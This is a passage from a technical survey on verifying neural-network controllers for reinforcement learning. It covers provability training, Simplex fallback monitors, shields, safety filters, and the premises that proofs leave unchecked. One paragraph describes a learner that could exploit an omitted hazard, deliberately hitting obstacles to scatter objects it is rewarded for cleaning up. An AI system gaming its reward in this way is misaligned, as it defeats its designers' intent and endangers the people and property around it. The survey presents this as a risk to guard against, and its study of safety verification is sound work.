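| Task | State variables | Steps proved | Steps proved, best baseline | Reward | Highest baseline reward |
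|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car avoiding moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The gain is large on every task, but the proofs still cover only a short time. The quadrotors act every 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds. A full episode has 500 steps. In simulation, the new controllers had no violations over full episodes from 10 million sampled starting states, which is strong statistical evidence about the simulated system but not a proof.

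On some tasks, the baselines' short horizons also exaggerate their weakness, because a single unproved cell ends the count for the whole region. In lane following, the proof for one baseline stopped at seven steps for the whole region, although 99.8% of the cells passed at 80 steps. The weakness is clearer for the quadrotor with moving obstacles, where the verifier could not prove a single cell safe for 50 steps. Four of the five baselines were still safe in more than 99% of simulated runs on that task, so high measured safety is evidently as poor a guide to provability as high reward.

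Provable controllers lose little reward except in lane following, where the controller's reward was 44% lower than the best baseline's. Training can make the proof easier by making the controller more cautious, and only the ordinary loss term discourages this.

All five proofs assume that a known ReLU network describes the dynamics exactly. The researchers trained networks with two layers of 6 to 16 units to approximate each system's equations. These networks are much smaller than the learned models in the section on learners. The proofs don't account for the approximation error, so they apply only to the networks.

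### Training on sets of states

Sensor noise causes a problem similar to that of a wide starting region, because the verifier has to consider every reading the noise could produce. *Adversarial training* prepares a controller for noise by searching for a harmful reading and training on it. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) instead train the controller on all possible readings at once.

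Their method encloses the readings in a *zonotope*, a set described by a centre and a list of directions in which it extends. It passes the zonotope through the policy network, which gives a set that contains every action the controller might take. In the simpler of two versions, and for a single control, training increases

Q(s, c) − λ ln d

where c is the centre of the action set, d is its width, and Q is the critic's estimate of future reward. The first term improves the action at the centre. The second pulls all the other actions towards it. A fuller version also passes sets through the critic.

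Penalising the width can make the controller slower to bring the state to zero, as the one-number system illustrates. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 and u is −k times the reading, the possible actions span a range of 0.2k, so the penalty favours a small k. At k = 0.5, the sensor error moves the next state by at most 0.05, compared with 0.11 at k = 1.1. But with a perfect sensor, the controller would remove only 40% of the distance from zero at each step at k = 0.5, and all of it at k = 1.1.

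The experiments show the same trade-off. A simulated quadrotor that moves only up and down reached its target more slowly after set-based training, and with little or no noise it could perform worse than a conventionally trained one. With more noise, it clearly performed better. Wendl and colleagues could verify their controllers for perturbations up to nine times larger than the other methods allowed.

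Controllers from adversarial training did better than standard ones against the attacks they had trained on. But their guaranteed worst-case reward was no better, because the guarantee has to cover every possible reading, not just those the attack finds.

The section on verification described a similar saving for CORA, which represents sets in much the same way as the training method. Other verifiers benefit too. On a navigation task with an obstacle, four tools tried to verify a standard controller and a set-trained one:

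| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 seconds | 2 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 seconds | 21 seconds |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 4 seconds |
| NNV | Not verified | 1,903 seconds |

These controllers have two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The researchers could test robustness only with attacks for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, because existing verifiers do not support its dynamics.

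### VESPA: restarting training before the failure

VESPA, from König and colleagues, uses the verifier to choose where training episodes begin. Its policy is a decision tree instead of a neural network. Each branch checks whether one state variable exceeds a threshold, for example whether the pole leans by more than 0.02 radians. Each leaf therefore covers a box in the state space and gives one action for the whole box.

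In the section on verification, interval bounds were loose because 1.1x and u both depended on x. Constant actions remove that source of error. Suppose a tree for the one-number system chooses u = −0.3 when x is above 0.2 and u = 0 otherwise, and x starts between 0 and 0.3. The verifier splits this range at 0.2 and computes the exact range of the next x for each piece, which is 0 to 0.22 for the lower piece and −0.08 to 0.03 for the upper piece.

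VESPA runs this loop:

1. **Verify.** Cut the set of starting states at the tree's thresholds, apply the dynamics to each piece, and repeat for up to 200 steps. Discard any piece that lies inside another piece with the same action.
2. **Trace back.** When a piece enters the unsafe region, use the record of its actions to compute where it was several steps earlier.
3. **Fine-tune.** Start half of the training episodes in these earlier regions and half in the ordinary starting region, and train with PPO.
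4. **Verify again.** Keep the new tree only if its proof is at least as good as the old one's.

Tracing back matters because the controller learns nothing useful from the violation itself, which comes too late to correct. The weak motor from the first section can push by at most 0.08. If the tree does not push at all when x is 0.75, x grows to 0.825, 0.908, 0.998 and 1.098. From 0.825 onwards, even full power cannot stop the growth. At 0.75, a push of 0.08 reduces x to 0.745, so an episode that starts at 0.75 can reward the correct action. For CartPole, König and colleagues trace back ten steps, a value they chose by experiment.

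The baseline for VESPA was an identical loop, except that it started every episode in the ordinary starting region. It also used the verifier to accept or reject each new tree, so the comparison measures only the benefit of starting episodes from counterexamples.

On CartPole, the mean number of verified steps across 48 runs rose from 63.8 to at least 85.1 after two iterations of VESPA. The alternative took ten iterations to reach the same level. VESPA finished with at least 92.7 verified steps, just under two seconds of balancing. Earlier verifiers for tree policies had verified only ten steps.

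These means are lower bounds because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 VESPA runs. No run produced a proof for all 200 steps. The average return fell from 496 to 423, compared with 477 for the alternative. König and colleagues suggest that the return fell because fine-tuning episodes ended at step 200, whereas the return counts 500 steps. The 200-step requirement would not penalise a controller that keeps the pole up for 200 steps while letting the cart drift towards the end of the track.

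In the MountainCar task, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. It must reach the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. None of the 12 original trees met this requirement. VESPA produced a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs, and the mean return rose from 84 to 92.

The alternative succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so the counterexample starts can account for only a small part of the improvement. VESPA ended with more of the starting region proved than the alternative in 13 pairs of runs, less in five and the same amount in 42. Even if all the pairs were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Most of the gain probably comes from further training and using the verifier to choose which trees to keep. In MountainCar, the traced-back regions all lie inside the ordinary starting region, so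 the alternative could reach them by chance.

### Safety costs from verification

The methods so far need a model of the dynamics because they follow the system over many steps. A one-step check needs no such model, so any learner could add this kind of check to its reward. The usual safety cost is an indicator, equal to 1 when the system enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Farinelli and colleagues, 2023) points out that a learner using this cost must visit many unsafe states before it can estimate which actions are risky.

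*Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) replaces the indicator cost with a *violation value*, the share of a region of states that the policy would handle wrongly. Suppose a robot's sensors show an obstacle ahead and the policy turns away, so the indicator cost is 0. But if the policy would drive forward on 30% of similar readings, the violation value is 0.3, and the learner receives a penalty before any collision.

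Someone has to write the safety properties, which specify which actions are wrong in which region. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) had already automated part of this by building the properties during training from the learner's cost signal. The first examples still come from unsafe experience, but each one then gives information about nearby states.

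Exact verification after every few updates would be far too slow, so the 2025 method estimates the violation value from samples, with a probabilistic guarantee on the estimate's accuracy. With 1,000 samples, an estimate of 0.3 is accurate to within about 0.03. This is accurate enough for a training penalty, but the finished policy still needs a sound check. On standard benchmarks and real robot navigation, the penalty reduced the number of unsafe states the learner encountered and improved its performance compared with existing methods.

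### Samples, computation or neither

VESPA gives the clearest measurement of sample use, because each iteration takes 100,000 environment steps. On CartPole, VESPA needed two iterations (200,000 steps), while the alternative needed ten (a million steps). But training the original trees had already taken 50 million steps, so VESPA reduced the total by less than 2%. On MountainCar, it used 22% fewer fine-tuning steps, after original training of at least a million steps. Verifier feedback therefore made the repair phase more sample-efficient but hardly changed the number of steps needed to learn the task.

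All these steps took place in a simulator, where VESPA can start an episode in any state. To start one ten steps before a predicted fall on a physical CartPole, someone would have to release the pole at a precise angle and turning speed while the cart was moving. A learned model could supply those episodes, but the controller would then also train on the model's errors.

The violation value is more likely to reduce the number of real interactions needed, because it extracts more information from each unsafe event and needs no special starting states. Wu and colleagues did not count interactions in any of their measures of success, so their results are not evidence either way.

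These methods usually increase computation during training. The simpler version of set-based training takes up to twice as long as standard training, and the fuller version takes four to five times as long. On the navigation task, the simpler version adds about 2 seconds per ten training epochs but shortens the final CORA check by 421 seconds, which offsets the time added over about 2,100 epochs. VESPA needs a new verification at each iteration, which typically takes three minutes on CartPole and 23 seconds on MountainCar, both on powerful graphics processors. The strongest computational argument for these methods is that the alternative may never finish, as the 21 failed CartPole trees suggest.

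Training for provability could also reduce the data needed to model the system, because the proof could then allow a larger model error. In the one-number example, raising k from 0.5 to 1.1 lowers the four-piece bound from 0.85 to 0.55, so the proof holds for model errors up to ε = 0.45 instead of 0.15. By the covering argument in the section on data, tripling ε cuts the samples needed by a factor of three in one dimension and 729 in six. The experiments in this section did not test this, because Wu and colleagues, König and colleagues, and Wendl and colleagues all take the dynamics as given in their proofs.

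## Fallback controllers and monitors after deployment

The step-by-step proofs in the last section cover at most 200 steps, but a machine in service may take millions. Instead of extending the proof, an engineer can guard the unproved network with a fallback controller, as shields do during learning. In service, this safeguard has to work for as long as the machine runs, and its computations have to run on the machine's own computer and finish within each control interval.

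### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which is older than deep learning. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A monitor reads the state at every step and switches between this controller and a fallback controller. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback controller in advance, so the machine stays safe even if the advanced controller has faults.

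This guarantee holds only if the fallback controller works from the state in which it takes over and the monitor switches while recovery is still possible. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) expresses both conditions through the set of *recoverable* states. These are safe states from which the fallback controller keeps the machine within this set, so the set is invariant under that controller. Commonly, the monitor switches as soon as the state leaves a smaller set, made by shrinking the recoverable set by the furthest the machine can move in one step.

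In the one-number system, suppose again that the motor can push by at most 0.08 and the disturbance is at most 0.05. The recoverable states lie between −0.3 and 0.3. A monitor that reads only the state must allow for the worst push from the network and the worst disturbance, which together take a positive x to 1.1x + 0.13. This stays within 0.3 only if x is at most about 0.15, so the fallback controller has to act beyond that point. If the monitor needs a full step to compute its result, the network acts once more before the fallback can take over, so the threshold drops to about 0.02 and the network has very little room to operate.

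In the traditional design, the fallback controller stays in control once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the network and to retrain it while the machine runs. As with a shield, retraining the network does not weaken the guarantee. The case studies include a rover crossing an obstacle field and an artificial pancreas.

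### Checking a certificate around the current state

A barrier function can tell the monitor when to switch, but verifying it over the whole state space may take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* checks it only where the machine could soon be. A grid that needs a million points in six dimensions needs only about ten along a single path. Nobody knows the exact path in advance, so the monitor checks a cone of possible paths, which is small if it looks only a short time ahead:

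1. From the observed state, compute a cone that contains every state the machine could reach within the lookahead, for any action within the controller's limits.
2. If the cone contains no unsafe state, do nothing.
3. Otherwise, search between the current state and an unsafe one for the boundary where the barrier function is zero.
4. Check the barrier conditions there and in neighbouring regions inside the cone. The barrier is a ReLU network and is linear in each region, so each check is a small set of linear inequalities.
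5. If a check fails, trigger the fallback.

The monitor needs the system's equations but no access to the controller. If the monitor reads the state every 0.1 seconds and the fallback needs h seconds of warning, the soundness theorem requires each check to look h + 0.2 seconds ahead and finish within 0.1 seconds. A positive result then guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the machine's path for at least the next h seconds.

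The test was a simulated satellite rendezvous with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even with a lookahead of 200 steps (20 seconds). A conventional verifier took 50 seconds on a barrier network with two layers of eight neurons, and had not finished after two hours on one with eight layers of 16 neurons. On the larger network, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 40 steps, and in 164 with a lookahead of 200.

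A warning means that the certificate's conditions fail somewhere in the cone, but an accident may not be imminent. A long lookahead gives the fallback more time, but here it would have interrupted half the runs. The reported times are averages, whereas the theorem requires every check to finish on time. Checks can take longer near the edge of the certified set, where the fallback may also react too late. The method helps with the second Simplex condition, timely switching, but the engineer still has to supply a working fallback.

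### Repairing a certificate after the surroundings change

A valid certificate can become invalid if something new appears, such as a rockfall in a mine that a robot inspects every day. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, repair the certificate in a box around the new obstacle and keep the original policy and certificate everywhere else. They try the cheapest repair first:

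1. Keep the policy and refit only the last layer of the certificate network. The conditions are linear in those weights, so a linear program can find them.
2. Adjust the policy inside the box as well, using gradient descent to reduce the remaining violations.
3. Retrain both the policy and the certificate inside the box.

The conditions apply at grid points, with a margin derived from Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. A final check proves that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever a trajectory enters or leaves the box.

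They tested this on two small control benchmarks, B1 and B2, and on two standard tasks:

| Task | Repair, first obstacle | Second obstacle | Third obstacle | Full retraining, first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 seconds | 14 seconds | 14 seconds | 1,516 seconds |
| B2 | 50 seconds | 54 seconds | 11 seconds | 1,310 seconds |
| Mountain Car | 322 seconds | 29 seconds | 29 seconds | 1,114 seconds |
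| Pendulum | 932 seconds | 83 seconds | 86 seconds | Not finished after 7,200 seconds |

Later repairs are mostly faster because each starts from the previous repaired certificate. Lv and colleagues report an average speed-up of 17.3 times over full retraining, but this covers only the three cases in which retraining finished, where the speed-up ranged from 3.5 to 26 times. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% below the original policy's.

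Over 200 runs on B1 with three obstacles, the repairs took 96 seconds in total, while a shield took 573 seconds and intervened 1,354 times. For an obstacle that stays in place, a single repair clearly takes less computing time. But a machine cannot safely keep moving for a minute, let alone 15, while its certificate is invalid, so it has to stop or switch to a fallback controller until the repair is done. The repair method also assumes known dynamics and sensors that detect the whole obstacle, and its grid limits it to systems with few state variables.

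### Running a shield only where it is needed

Shields can use a lot of computation if they check every action. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn the shield off at run time wherever they have already proved the network's choices safe. They use sampling to find regions of the input space that look safe, then try to prove each one safe with the verifier Marabou.

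The main test was Particle World, in which an agent must cross a plane to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The five best of more than 250 trained policies had no collisions in 100 trials, but verification found unsafe inputs for all five. A shield that checked every action prevented collisions but multiplied computing time by 31 to 40. The selective version was active 29% to 45% of the time and multiplied computing time by 13 to 22. Verification ran once before deployment and took about two hours per policy.

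In a second task, where a robot navigates without a map, the factor fell from about 4.5 to between 1.5 and 3.6. Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou proofs for this task, so the evidence for the regions without a shield is only statistical. In both tasks, the engineer also needs to know the dynamics to write the shield's requirements.

### A safety filter learned from experience

A *predictive safety filter* changes the proposed action as little as possible instead of switching controllers. It looks for the closest action that can begin an N-step plan in which every state and action stays within its limits and the last state lies in a set already known to be safe. If the dynamics are linear, the filter solves a quadratic program, minimising a squared distance under linear constraints whose coefficients come from the dynamics.

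*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the quadratic program but learns its parameters with PPO, using a reward that penalises safety violations and unnecessary changes to the controller's action. A network computes the filtered action by performing a fixed number of solver steps, typically ten.

This structure makes a proof possible after training. Yin and colleagues define an optimisation problem over all safe states and all proposed actions, and prove that the filter keeps the system safe forever if the problem's minimum is not negative. But the problem contains the true dynamics, so the proof needs a model even though the training does not. In the one-number system without a disturbance, suppose the learned filter allows any u up to 0.95 − 1.2x. If the true factor is 1.2, the next x is at most 0.95 and the filter respects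 the upper limit. If the factor is 1.1, the filter allows x to move from −1 to 1.05, which is above the limit.

The theorem also assumes linear dynamics and a solver that runs until it converges. The simulated CartPole in their experiments is nonlinear, and ten solver steps may not be enough for it to converge. They report no computed certificate for any of their three test systems, so the evidence for the trained filters is experimental.

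The experimental evidence for the learned quadratic program as a safety filter is good. On CartPole, with the largest errors added to the proposed actions, an unfiltered controller broke the limits on 85% of steps, and one filtered by an ordinary neural network broke them on 9.6%. With the learned quadratic program, there were no violations in 100 episodes. A conventional filter with a linearised model failed because its solver found no feasible plan. The learned filter needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step on CartPole, compared with 2.2 million for the conventional one. It also had no violations on a two-state system and a system of four water tanks.

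### Switching on the learner's own value estimate

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, use the learner's critic to choose between a trained policy and a fallback. Their CALF-Wrapper needs no model of the dynamics at run time. It stores the critic's value for the starting state, then applies these rules at each step:

- In the goal region, the fallback acts.
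- Elsewhere, if the critic's value for the current state exceeds the stored value by at least a threshold ν, the learned policy acts and the new value replaces the stored one.
- Otherwise, the learned policy acts with a probability that shrinks over time, and the fallback acts the rest of the time.

The critic's output has an upper limit, so the stored value can rise by ν only finitely often. The shrinking probabilities have a finite sum, so the learned policy also acts by chance only finitely often. After some step, only the fallback acts. If the fallback reaches the goal from every state with at least some fixed probability, so does the combined controller. This holds even if the critic is inaccurate.

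However, the guarantee does not provide a useful deadline. In the Pendulum task, the upper limit is 0 and ν is 0.0155. If the critic's first value were −100, the second rule would let the learned policy act about 6,450 times, far more than the 200 steps in an episode.

Malaniya and colleagues tested well-trained policies with a cautious setting called Guarded, which on Pendulum reduces the random chance to 8% after 50 steps. Over 100 trials per task, both the fallback alone and the wrapper always reached the goal:

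| Task | Return, fallback alone | Return, learned policy alone | Learned policy reached the goal | Return, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 | −341 | 77% | −203 |
| CartPole, swinging the pole up | −763 | −625 | 92% | −481 |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 | −539 | 100% | −498 |

In a fourth task, where a robot can pick up a treasure on its way to the goal, the wrapper raised the return from −30 with the fallback alone to 33. Across the four tasks, 56% to 85% of the actions still came from the fallback. Each decision took less than 0.3 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card.

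A poorly trained policy can make the wrapper much worse than the fallback alone. With an early version of the underwater vehicle's policy, Guarded still reached the goal every time, but its return was −1,889. The most permissive setting reached the goal in 10% of trials because the fallback took over too late.

Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper does not prevent constraint violations. The underwater vehicle is supposed to avoid a contaminated zone on its way to the surface, but one that crosses the zone and then surfaces still meets the theorem's guarantee. The wrapper guarantees eventual success but does not replace a shield.

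### Training with a filter and then removing it

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter only during training in simulation, because humanoid robots have little computing time to spare and noisy estimates of their state make run-time filters unreliable. The filter relies on a hand-written barrier function h, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It enforces a control barrier function condition, which limits the rate at which h may fall to αh. With α = 1 per second, a robot half a metre from an obstacle may approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second. If the policy's action breaks this rule, a short formula computes the closest action that obeys it. The policy also loses reward for breaking the rule and for the size of the correction, so that it learns to propose safe actions itself.

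They measured the effect in 1,000 random environments where a point moves around obstacles to a goal:

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter alone came to depend on it, and without it did worse than a policy with no safety training. The safety reward accounts for nearly all of the success after the filter is removed. Training with both the filter and the reward gave a 92.7% success rate, against 91.9% for the reward alone, a difference that could be due to chance. With random disturbances to the motion, the combination's advantage was clearer, at 91.7% against 87.6%, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1% to about 8%.

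Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and ran them on the robot without a filter. The robot used a camera to locate obstacles and steered around them even when the operator's command would have caused a collision. It climbed stairs without seeing them, including 30-centimetre steps on which a policy trained without the filter and safety reward stumbled. Yang and colleagues report no success rate for these hardware tests.

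The theorem concerns a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, under a controller that always obeys the rule above. If the simulation's time steps are short enough and the point stays in a bounded region, h never falls more than a small amount below zero, and that amount approaches zero as the steps get shorter. This justifies using the simple formula in training, but the deployed network has no safety proof. The theorem does not show that the trained network obeys the rule once the filter is removed, that the robot's legs produce the commanded velocity, or that the camera locates the obstacles correctly.

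### Whether a fallback needs the missing model

Engineers also have to prove that a fallback controller works, which they cannot do without a model of the system. If they had a good model, they might not have needed a learned controller.

The usual reply is that the fallback only has to be safe, not good at the task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers need not be functionally equivalent. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. A rough model can be enough to verify a fallback this simple. In the one-number system with a disturbance of at most 0.05, the fallback u = −1.1x keeps x between −1 and 1 for any true factor from 0.15 to 2.05.

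The reply is weaker when the machine has little spare power. With the motor limited to 0.08, the recoverable states shrink to between −0.1 and 0.1 if the factor could be as high as 1.3. A poor model still permits a safe fallback, but the learned controller can then operate only in a much smaller range of states. The reply does not apply to the CALF-Wrapper, because its fallback has to complete the task by itself.

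*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks at run time instead of verifying the fallback controller in advance. The fallback can therefore be another neural network. In one case study, the checks provably prevented collisions among F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. However, the checks still depend on predicting what each command will do.

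Walking robots are the hardest case because they may have no simple safe manoeuvre. An aircraft can pull up and a car can brake, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-stride falls over. The same problem arose with the one-legged Hopper, which never hopped under Goodall and Belardinelli's shield.

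## What a proof about a model leaves unproved

Proofs about a controller, shield or monitor assume that the sensors report the state correctly, and they rest on other premises that the verifier does not check. For example, a fallback controller cannot brake for an obstacle that the camera misses.

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a small example in which these premises are easy to find. A car at position x approaches a stop sign at position m with speed v. It can brake at rate b or accelerate at rate A, and it chooses again every T seconds. The car provably never passes the sign if it accelerates only when

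2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(AT² + 2Tv)

and brakes otherwise. With b = 5, A = 2 and T = 0.1, a car travelling at 20 metres per second may accelerate only if the sign is at least 42.8 metres away. The proof is correct, but a real car could still crash for any of these reasons:

- **The specification omits a hazard.** The car stops at the sign, and the car behind runs into it.
- **The sensors report the wrong state.** The camera places the sign 5 metres too far away, or misses it.
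- **The world differs from the data.** On a wet road b is 3, and the car needs 67 metres to stop instead of 40.
- **The model leaves out a delay.** The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the car travels another 6 metres.
- **The verifier is wrong.** A bug or a rounding error produces a false proof.
- **The deployed program is not the verified one.** Someone has retrained the network or compressed its weights.

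The section on data covered the wet road, which affects how far ε can be trusted. The other premises need different kinds of evidence.

### A true theorem about the wrong situation

A theorem prover checks that a formula is true, but not that it describes the intended situation. The introductory example in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) is a point at position x that must keep clear of an obstacle at position o. In the printed formula, x starts greater than o and the speed is never negative, so the point moves away from the obstacle and the theorem would hold even if the point never braked. Swapping x and o gives the formula they evidently meant. The slip probably did no harm, because most of their experiments use models that other researchers had already verified.

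One can catch this kind of mistake by replacing the controller with a reckless one and checking that the proof fails. Tests like this cannot find a hazard that nobody wrote down. Learning makes such omissions more dangerous, because a learner will exploit an omitted hazard if doing so earns reward. In one of Hunt and colleagues' tasks, the agent earns reward for cleaning up scattered objects, and hitting an obstacle scatters more of them, so the agent could hit obstacles to create more objects to clean up. The safety constraint rules this out only because the designers thought to forbid hitting obstacles.

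### Learning from images behind a verified constraint

The shields described earlier mostly read the state directly from a simulator. Hunt and colleagues wanted a policy that learns from camera images, with a proof that still applies. Their method, VSRL, works as follows:

1. Before reinforcement learning starts, train an object detector to locate the objects that matter for safety. The training images show one picture of each object, pasted onto a background in many positions and rotations.
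2. Use the prover KeYmaera X to establish which actions are safe for given object positions, as in Justified Speculative Control.
3. During learning, let the policy network choose an action from the whole image. The detector extracts the positions, and a monitor checks the action against the proof.
4. If the check fails, execute a randomly chosen safe action instead.

The detector needs to recognise only the objects that affect safety. In a game where the agent collects crosses and avoids circles, the detector locates the agent and the circles, and the policy network learns about the crosses by itself. An earlier version by Fulton and colleagues, FOSSIL, used template matching for the same purpose on the Atari game Road Runner.

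VSRL had no unsafe actions on any of four tasks, even at the start of training. The figures below are medians over at least four runs:

| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses, avoid circles | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
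| Clean up scattered objects | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The safety theorem assumes that the detector places every relevant object within a distance ε of its true position, and that the designer knows the maximum number of objects. It also assumes that the models of the dynamics and the controller are correct, and that every state safe actions can reach has at least one safe action. Hunt and colleagues call these assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. That is fair for their simple drawn graphics, where an object looks much the same every time, but much less so for a street, where a detector's most dangerous error is to miss a pedestrian altogether, which a small ε does not cover.

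The theorem's conclusion is also about the positions the detector reports. For it to hold for the true positions, the specification needs a safety margin at least as large as the detector's error. The model must also allow for errors that change between frames. If the detector places a parked car at 10.0 metres and then at 10.3 metres, the car appears to have moved, and a model with stationary obstacles does not cover that transition.

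Speed is even harder to estimate, because a single image does not show it. Suppose the stop-sign car estimates its speed from two position readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, each wrong by up to 0.1 metres. The estimate can then be wrong by 2 metres per second. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second but measures 18, it will calculate a stopping distance of 32.4 metres when it actually needs 40. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but delays the estimate.

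### What later work has verified about vision

Verifiers have since become much better at proving that small changes to an image do not change a network's answer. Three benchmarks in the 2026 competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, are close to what a camera-guided machine needs:

- **Object detection.** The network is a reduced version of the detector YOLOv2 for images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property requires that, under any small change to the pixels, at least one bounding box still identifies the same object with sufficient confidence.
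- **Camera movement.** The property requires an indoor object classifier to keep its answer when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees.
- **Realistic distortion.** A second network generates sheared versions of a handwritten digit, and the classifier has to recognise all of them. The result covers only the distortions that the second network can produce.

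Even this kind of robustness is hard to guarantee for every image. The same competition includes classifiers trained so that their robustness can be proved. The best of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, classifies 84% of test images correctly. For 66% of the test images, the verifier could prove that the classification stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 0.8% of its range. With changes of up to 3%, the best figure falls to 35%.

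VSRL instead needs the reported position to be within ε of the true one in every image the camera could take. Nobody can write that as a condition on pixels, because it would require a formula for what a pedestrian looks like. Fulton and colleagues suggest verifying partial requirements, such as object permanence, which means that a car visible in one frame should not vanish in the next. They note that such requirements need better tools, because verifiers for image networks don't account for time, while verifiers for control systems are designed mainly for models with few variables, such as the 10 to 15 equations that might describe a car.

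### Why a proof in latent space is not about the machine

World models such as DreamerV3 need no object detector, because they predict a latent state z instead of positions. A verifier could prove that z never enters some forbidden region. To conclude that the machine is safe, an engineer needs two further facts:

1. Every image of every physically unsafe state has a z inside the forbidden region.
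2. The z of the next real image always lies within a known distance of the predicted one.

The first can fail because an encoder may merge safe and unsafe states when the difference does not affect later rewards (see the section on learners). In the one-number system, the encoder might output z = min(x, 0.8), which gives z = 0.8 for both the safe state x = 0.85 and the unsafe state x = 1.05. If the forbidden region is z > 0.8, the verifier will prove that z never enters it, whatever the controller does. If the region includes z = 0.8, a proof that z avoids it excludes the unsafe states, but also every safe state from 0.8 to 1.

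*LS3* (2021), a method that learns a safe set in latent space for robots guided by cameras, notes that images do not readily expose the features that determine safety. One remedy is to train an extra output that estimates a physical quantity, such as the angle of a pole. If that estimate is never wrong by more than 1 degree, proving that it stays below 11 degrees also proves that the true angle stays below 12. But the 1-degree bound has to hold for every image, an assumption VSRL also makes about its detector. An engineer can at least measure the error in a laboratory with an angle sensor on the pole's hinge.

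### Delays and hidden variables

A delay can reverse the ranking of two controllers. In the section on certificates, u = −1.1x tolerated a larger model error than any other controller for the one-number system. Suppose the controller always receives the state from one step earlier, and x has been steady at 0.5. Without any disturbance, x then moves to 0, −0.55, −0.61, −0.06, 0.60 and so on, in growing swings that pass 1 on the twelfth step. With the weaker controller u = −0.5x, which tolerated less model error without the delay, x still settles at zero from the same start.

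Including the previous state in the model solves this problem, but it doubles the number of state variables and makes the proof harder. Other hidden variables, such as a motor's temperature or another driver's intentions, may be impossible to measure. Fulton and colleagues point out that a proof also needs a model of every other agent's decisions. The model can allow several choices in each state, but it must include every choice the agent might make.

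### When the verifier is wrong

Researchers usually test a verifier by comparing its results with those of other tools. This fails on hard problems, where only one tool reports a proof and nobody can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the Marabou team reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and the organisers later found these results unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built verification problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs, and used a second training objective to remove counterexamples that are easier to find. A search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each did not find the 206 planted counterexamples that remained. Any verifier that declares a problem safe when it contains one of these counterexamples must have an error.

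Three of the four verifiers reported false properties as proved. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 19 of 20 false properties of vision transformers. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in one of their modes, each declared ten faulty instances safe. Both tools use the same library, which treated the windows of an average-pooling layer as always side by side, so it computed wrong bounds without warning when they overlapped. The library's developers have fixed the fault. Agreement between the two tools would not have been evidence of safety here, because the error was in the code they share.

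Most of the networks exposed no errors, and small controllers rarely contain pooling layers. The practical risk is greatest when a team verifies a kind of network that few people have tried before.

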